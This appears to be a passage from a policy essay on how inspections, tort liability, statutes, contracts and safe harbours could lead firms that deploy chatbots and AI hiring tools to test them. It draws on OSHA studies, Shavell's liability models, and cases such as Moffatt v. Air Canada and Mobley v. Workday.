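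If inspections work mainly through threat, firms cited for breaking a rule should improve more than firms inspected but not cited. Evidence from Washington State is mixed. The state's Department of Labor and Industries (2020) found that citations significantly increased the effect of inspections among medium-sized firms, but the department (2022) later found a difference that could have been due to chance. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because a cited firm also has a known fault to fix.

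The way an agency communicates can also affect whether employers respond. OSHA tested changes to its citation process based on behavioural science, and Mathematica's *Pilot OSHA Citation Process Increases Employer Responsiveness (Brief)* reports that the share of employers responding to citations rose by about four to five percentage points. Responding to a citation does not mean fixing the hazard, but the result suggests that some employers who ignore a regulator are confused or disorganised rather than defiant.

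The best evidence that the threat of publicity alone improves safety comes from workplaces that no inspector had visited. In 2009, OSHA began sending press releases about serious violations to local media and trade publications when the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*. A plant fined just over that amount is probably much like one fined just under it, except for the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff to measure how publicity about one workplace affected others. After a press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

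Nobody had toured these other workplaces and listed their faults, so their managers must have been able to find and fix at least some hazards without help. A lack of capacity was therefore not what had stopped them from fixing those hazards earlier. Johnson's evidence suggests that they mainly wanted to avoid a costly reaction from their own workers, who might, for example, demand higher pay to work somewhere dangerous. The press release could also have taught them something, since it described a violation that they might have had too. Press releases may work less well as unions and local newspapers decline, according to an American Economic Association article on the study.

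An experiment could separate the effect of an inspector's instruction from the effect of possible fines. The same person would visit every workplace with the same checklist, but would have the power to impose fines at only half of them, chosen at random. If both halves improved equally, the instruction would be enough. The proposed trial with online shops follows the same principle. A safety agency might refuse to run such an experiment, however, because it would have to let known violations go unpunished.

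### What inspectors of AI would need

No general body of inspectors visits businesses to check how they use AI. Bank examiners can ask about a bank's models, but New York City's department lacked the technical staff to check even 32 published audits of hiring tools. Inspectors would need training before they could threaten or instruct the heater firm.

Inspectors of AI systems would also need a clear standard to check against. A food inspector can check in a minute whether a fridge meets the legal limit of 8°C. There is no agreed acceptable error rate for a shop's chatbot, and two inspectors who chose different test questions might reach opposite conclusions about it. The caterers complained of this kind of inconsistency, which made them less willing to comply.

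Injuries at work are also much easier to count than most harm from AI. OSHA found dangerous workplaces through a yearly survey that asked employers about injuries and illnesses, and researchers used compensation claims to measure a 9% fall in injuries in California. A customer who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer about a warranty may never discover the mistake, and no public office would record it if she did. Food poisoning is in between, since people often know they are ill but not which meal caused it. The argument over Los Angeles shows that a safety rule can be hard to evaluate even with hospital records. An AI inspectorate would probably have to judge its work by repeatedly testing the same systems, because reports of harm would be too incomplete.

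A free advisory service could start sooner, since it would not need a complete set of rules. It could copy OSHA's condition that the employer must fix serious hazards. If a consultant found that the heater firm's chatbot gave out customers' addresses, the firm would have to disconnect the chatbot from the order records by an agreed date. If an employer refuses to fix a hazard, OSHA's consultants can report it to OSHA's inspectors. A consultant who advises on AI could report a leak of personal data to a privacy regulator where there is one, but would often have nobody to tell about a chatbot that gave dangerous advice on gas valves.

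## Liability for harm caused by a deployed system

No inspector checks what the heater firm's chatbot tells customers about gas valves, but a customer who gets hurt can sue. The risk of a lawsuit can give a firm a reason to test its system even when no regulator requires it and few competitors do so. The leading American case on this point is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which concerned two tugboats.

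In March 1928 the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose* left Virginia for ports further north, each towing three barges of coal. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and each lost the last barge in its line. Four other tugs on the same route had already taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, and the masters of three of them testified they had heard weather forecasts by radio. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had radios too, but these belonged to the masters and neither worked properly. Both masters admitted they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts.

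In *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the Southern District of New York held the tugs' owner liable largely because radios were already so common, citing testimony that 90% of tugs on that coast had one. The Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) reached the same result for a different reason. Judge Learned Hand found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the rest relied on their crews to provide them. He still held the owner liable because a suitable set cost little and was "reasonably reliable if kept up". He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

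A deployer therefore can't defend itself just by showing that nobody else in its business tests their systems. But Hand also accepted that reasonable care is usually what careful firms already do, and testing a chatbot takes much more work than maintaining a radio. An injured customer would also have to show that a reasonable test would have caught the error, whereas the tug masters' admissions made the equivalent point easy to prove in Hand's case.

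### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a firm that causes harm pays for it only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays however careful it was. According to Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008), negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

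Shavell compares the rules with a simple model. A firm spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for everyone together is the one that minimises

> x + p(x) × h

A strictly liable firm pays for both its precautions and the harm it causes, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the expected total. A negligence rule can produce the same choice if the court requires exactly that level of care. A firm that provides it owes nothing for any accident that still happens, while a firm that provides less risks paying for the whole harm.

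The two rules can produce different results when a firm also decides whether to take the risk at all. In the heater firm example, the order lookup carries a 2% yearly chance of a $500,000 incident. Testing halves that chance, and disconnecting the chatbot from the order records eliminates it but loses the firm $3,000 in staff savings. The table shows each choice's yearly cost to the firm if every injured customer claimed successfully and the court accepted testing as proper care.

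| Choice | Skilled staff, strict liability | Skilled staff, negligence | No skilled staff, strict liability | No skilled staff, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the connection, don't test | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Keep the connection and test | $7,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 | $8,000 |
| Disconnect | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

Both firms disconnect the chatbot under strict liability, but under negligence the skilled firm tests it and keeps the connection, because after testing it owes nothing for harm from the remaining 1% risk. Its customers still face $5,000 of expected harm a year, without compensation. Shavell argues more generally that negligence rules can lead people to take enough care but do too much of the risky activity, because courts mostly judge how carefully someone did something rather than whether they should have done it.

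### Firms that can't pay and customers who don't sue

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each approach costs to administer.

The heater firm understands its returns policy better than any regulator could, which is a reason to rely on liability for deployers. The other factors are less favourable. A customer won't sue over a loss smaller than the cost of suing, even if the firm could have prevented the loss for a hundredth of its value. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

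Courts could in theory correct for harm that goes unpunished if they awarded the victims who do collect more than they lost. If only one in five victims collects, damages of five times the harm would restore the firm's incentive to prevent it. But larger damages don't help if the firm can't pay them.

A firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. This gives it less reason to take care. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because 70% of the premium for full coverage would go toward losses it could not have paid itself.

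If the heater firm had skilled staff but only $120,000 in assets, it would do nothing under strict liability, because that would cost it an expected $2,400 a year, compared with $3,200 for testing and $3,000 for disconnecting. Under negligence, it would test, because testing would cost only the $2,000 of staff time. This agrees with Shavell's finding that a shortage of assets weakens incentives less under negligence than under strict liability. With only $90,000 in assets, though, the firm wouldn't test under either rule, because doing nothing would cost it $1,800.

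One remedy Shavell mentions is to also hold liable a party that has some control over the poorer firm. If that firm rents a chatbot, the other party could be the chatbot's vendor.

### Why a lack of skill is no excuse

Many deployers say they lack the expertise to test, but negligence law has rejected similar excuses since at least 1837. Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reprints the main English case, *Vaughan v. Menlove*. A landowner stacked damp hay near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for five weeks that it might catch fire, but he said "he would chance it". The stack caught fire and burned down the cottages.

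The landowner's lawyer argued that the court should ask only whether he had honestly used his best judgement, however poor. The court refused because that standard would vary with each person's abilities, and asked instead what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. The landowner knew about the danger and his own property was insured, so he may also have had little incentive to prevent the harm. A court would have found it hard to tell weak incentives from poor judgement, which is one practical argument for ignoring the difference.

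The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes later defended the rule on the ground that a clumsy person's accidents trouble the neighbours as much as a careless person's do. He allowed an exception for obvious disabilities, such as blindness, that make a precaution impossible. Even then, the person has to take other precautions. In a 1942 Pennsylvania case, a nearly blind salesman who walked without a cane fell into a trench and lost his claim, because the court thought he should have relied on a cane, a guide dog or a companion. In a later case, a blind man who was using a cane fell into an open cellarway, and the court did not treat him as automatically at fault.

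A firm that can't test its own chatbot might make up for this by hiring a consultant or using the vendor's test results. It can also give up the risky use. Liability makes these options more attractive because a firm isn't excused for being unable to test, but it doesn't make them cheaper or increase the number of trained testers.

Cost still matters in deciding what a reasonable firm would have done. In a 1947 case about another barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Hand suggested that a precaution is required if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Testing the heater firm's chatbot would prevent $5,000 of expected harm a year, so Hand's test would require it if the firm were skilled and could test for $2,000, but not if it were unskilled and testing cost $8,000. A court that held every shop to an ordinary shop's standard would have to decide which figure is ordinary.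 If few shops employ anyone who can test, the ordinary figure might be $8,000, and the court could decide that a reasonable shop wouldn't test. The court might still decide that a reasonable shop would have disconnected the order records.

### The steps between harm and testing

Several things have to happen before the threat of liability leads a deployer to test its system. The percentages below are invented, and each is the chance that a step happens if all the earlier ones have.

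| Step | How it can fail for a deployer | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The victim notices the harm | A customer believes a wrong answer about a warranty | 60% |
| The victim traces it to the system | A fraudster could have found the customer's address elsewhere | 70% |
| The victim makes a successful claim | The loss is too small to be worth a lawsuit | 50% |
| The firm can pay | A small firm has few assets | 95% |
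| The court treats testing as part of reasonable care | No accepted standard says what a shop should test | – |
| The firm knows about its liability and can test | The owner has never heard of such a case, or has no skilled staff | – |

Multiplying the first four figures gives about 20%, so a firm could bear only a fifth of the harm it causes even though no single step fails very often. Failures at these steps weaken the firm's incentive to prevent harm. The fifth step affects what the firm gains from testing. If courts don't count testing as proper care, a firm that tests still benefits from having fewer accidents, but has no better defence when one happens. The last step can fail because the firm lacks information or capacity, which larger damages wouldn't fix. The German website owners, for example, responded to a fine only after someone had told them about it.

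### A chatbot's wrong answer about a fare

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal upheld a small claim against the airline over its chatbot's mistake. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even after they had travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for a refund. The airline refused because its policy, stated on another page of its website, did not allow these refunds after travel.

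Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". It also saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

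Most of the steps in the table went unusually well. Moffatt discovered the error when the airline refused the refund, and had saved a screenshot. The tribunal was cheap and could be used without a lawyer, and an airline can easily pay C$812. But the award is too small to justify much testing, and the bad publicity probably mattered more. Testing that cost the airline C$2,000 a year would have had to prevent three such awards a year to pay for itself.

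The decision also gives other deployers little idea of how much testing would be enough, and it doesn't bind other courts. The tribunal didn't discuss how the airline should have checked the chatbot, and the airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked. Mondaq's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may have been a simpler program that gave pre-written replies. Either way, comparing its answers with the airline's bereavement policy would probably have revealed the error.

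### The lawsuit against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a much larger case, and the plaintiffs are suing the developer rather than the deployers. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used it and received only rejections, some within hours. He sued in February 2023. The judge rejected his claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but allowed his claim that its tools disadvantage certain groups, which doesn't require proof of intent.

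The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent" because the employers had plausibly handed over to it some of the work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*). In May 2025, the judge preliminarily allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim together (Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 applicants have joined.

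In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday's liability under that law depends on its own conduct, not on whether its customers are liable. In July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

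In September the plaintiffs asked to bring other claims as a class action. They cited testimony from a Workday witness that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked the judge to break up the age group. She will hear both matters on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

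It can be hard to trace a rejection to an AI system. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the great majority of those 15,000 people. Each employer chooses which features to switch on, and Workday says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the nearly 500 employers that had not enabled a disputed feature as from the 112 that had. The plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the data didn't include it.

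The data is missing partly because the work is divided between a developer and its deployers. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records because Workday had no legal right to demand the records from them. When the plaintiffs asked the customers for the data, some told them to get it from Workday.

Applicants can't count on the federal government to bring such cases for them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) supported Mobley's claims in an early brief, but had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). In September 2025 it told staff to close all investigations of practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. An applicant who has lost one possible job has little reason to pay for a lawsuit on their own. If the judge requires the applicants to sue separately, many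 will probably drop their claims, whether or not the claims have merit.

If Workday loses, it will have a strong reason to test on behalf of thousands of employers. The employers' incentive to test would change less, since the plaintiffs did not sue them.

### What the statutes require

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will extend strict liability to software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the directive covers products that come onto the market after that date. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses.

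The directive mainly applies to developers. If a chatbot's bad advice on a gas valve caused an explosion, an injured customer could have a claim against the vendor, and perhaps against the company that made the underlying model. The heater firm would be liable as a manufacturer if it had presented the software as its own product or substantially modified it, but it is unclear whether rewriting a chatbot's instructions counts as a substantial modification. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses such as Moffatt's, so people with those claims must rely on other laws. In 2025 the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove negligence claims over AI, including claims against deployers.

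The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, but only for certain uses, and the EU has postponed them. Deployers of "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants but not an ordinary shop's chatbot, will have to follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. They will not have to carry out a general evaluation of the system where they use it. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

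A 2024 Colorado law would have required deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to carry out impact assessments, but the state replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says it drops the impact assessments. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers certain rights. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

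Colorado deployers that want to test a system will also have less information from developers to guide them, as with the repeal of disclosure rules for hospital software. Colorado's old law would have required developers to give deployers summaries of training data and warnings of known discrimination risks. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* describes the replacement requirements as less extensive.

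Connecticut, by contrast, has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Like the tribunal's answer to Air Canada, the rule stops a company from blaming its software.

### Contracts that move the risk

When a court makes a deployer pay, the deployer may try to recover the money from its vendor. How much it gets usually depends on the contract. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to what the customer paid them over the past year. If the heater firm pays its vendor $6,000 a year and a fault in the vendor's system leads to $100,000 of successful claims, such a limit would leave the firm paying $94,000. A large bank might negotiate a better contract, but a 40-person firm will probably have to accept the vendor's terms.

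A contract can also move risk from the deployer to the developer through an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. An indemnity can weaken the deployer's reason to test, much as insurance can, unless the developer attaches conditions. Microsoft had promised to defend customers against copyright claims, and in 2023 it extended that promise to businesses that built products on its hosted OpenAI models. To qualify, a business had to test its product for copied material, deal with any serious problem it found and keep a report of the results. Few vendors know enough about a deployer's business, such as a shop's returns policy, to write a similar condition for wrong answers.

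Economists have measured how people's behaviour changes when the law moves liability between a manufacturer and a user. In 1994 the United States barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of the age limit in a 2012 study and estimated that the change reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Owners apparently took more care because they had less chance of compensation from the manufacturer. They retired old planes, made fewer night flights and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans.

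Protecting AI developers from lawsuits would not necessarily make deployers more careful. Pilots have a strong reason to fly carefully because they may die in a crash, whereas a shop's bad chatbot mostly harms its customers. If neither the developer nor the shop had to pay for that harm, neither would have much reason to test the chatbot. The aircraft study is better evidence that the law should consider what each side can control. For example, making the vendor pay for everything would give the heater firm less reason to look for wrong answers about its own returns policy.

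### When test results help the other side

Testing also creates evidence that can be used against the firm. Suppose the heater firm finds that its chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice about gas valves, but delays fixing it, and a customer is then hurt. The customer's lawyer can use the test report to show that the firm knew about the danger, just as the neighbour in *Vaughan* could point to five weeks of warnings. If the firm had never tested, it could at least say that it didn't know.

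Liability can discourage a firm from testing, because a court may see a damaging test report. For example, a skilled firm might bear $100,000 of the harm from a $500,000 incident without such a report, but $250,000 if the court saw one.

| | Chance of an incident | Firm's cost per incident | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Testing, with a damaging report | 1% | $250,000 | $2,500 |
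| Testing, with a report that shows proper care | 1% | $50,000 | $500 |

In the second row, testing halves the number of incidents but still raises the firm's expected legal costs by $500, not counting staff time. In the third row, the firm acted on what it found, so the report helps its defence. Testing therefore carries more legal risk for a firm that can find faults but not fix them, and small deployers often depend on a vendor for repairs.

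American courts generally don't allow a victim to prove negligence by pointing to repairs a firm made after the accident, because firms might otherwise delay repairs. That rule doesn't protect tests the firm ran beforehand, but legal privilege sometimes does. In May 2026 a judge in the Workday case refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and the purpose of the testing was legal advice. Workday had said in a public fact sheet that it tested for bias, but the judge held that this did not waive the privilege.

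Maatman and colleagues, who defend employers, advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. This may persuade some nervous companies to test, but it adds legal fees to the cost of staff. It may also make the tests less useful, because the Workday ruling depended on the company's statement that it had not tested for business purposes. A company that wants its engineers to run the same tests every week and act on the results could less easily make that statement. Applicants and customers know only that a test took place.

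### Whether safe harbours lead firms to test

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it has taken specified precautions. Test results that could otherwise be used against the firm can then help it defend itself. The best-known example for AI is a Texas law, in force since January 2026, that protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including red-teaming. The law also protects a company that finds a violation through an internal review, if it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the standards agency NIST.

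The defence is less useful than it sounds, because the Texas law mostly bans using AI with the intention of causing harm, for example by encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating. Testing is unlikely to reveal such a violation to a company that already knows what it intends. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give the company 60 days to correct a violation. The defence does not protect a deployer against a customer's negligence claim.

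Colorado's 2024 law contained a similar defence for companies that found and corrected violations through testing, but the state repealed the law before it took effect, so nobody can measure the defence's effect. Since 2018, Ohio has given firms that follow a recognised security framework a defence against some data-breach lawsuits, and other states have copied it. No published study seems to have measured whether this led more firms to adopt the frameworks.

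The closest evidence comes from environmental law. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find and report their own violations, and some states have granted them immunity. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report violations if they had immunity, and also if they had recently faced an inspection or other enforcement. The study measured reports rather than how carefully companies had looked for violations, but it suggests that protection works best when companies also fear enforcement.

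A safe harbour for AI testing would have the same limit. The skilled heater firm that bears a fifth of the harm expects to pay $2,000 a year for harm if it doesn't test, so complete immunity would only just cover the $2,000 cost of a proper test. But if a $500 test with easy questions also qualified, the firm would save $1,500 by running it. Its customers would face almost the same risk as before and would lose their right to sue.
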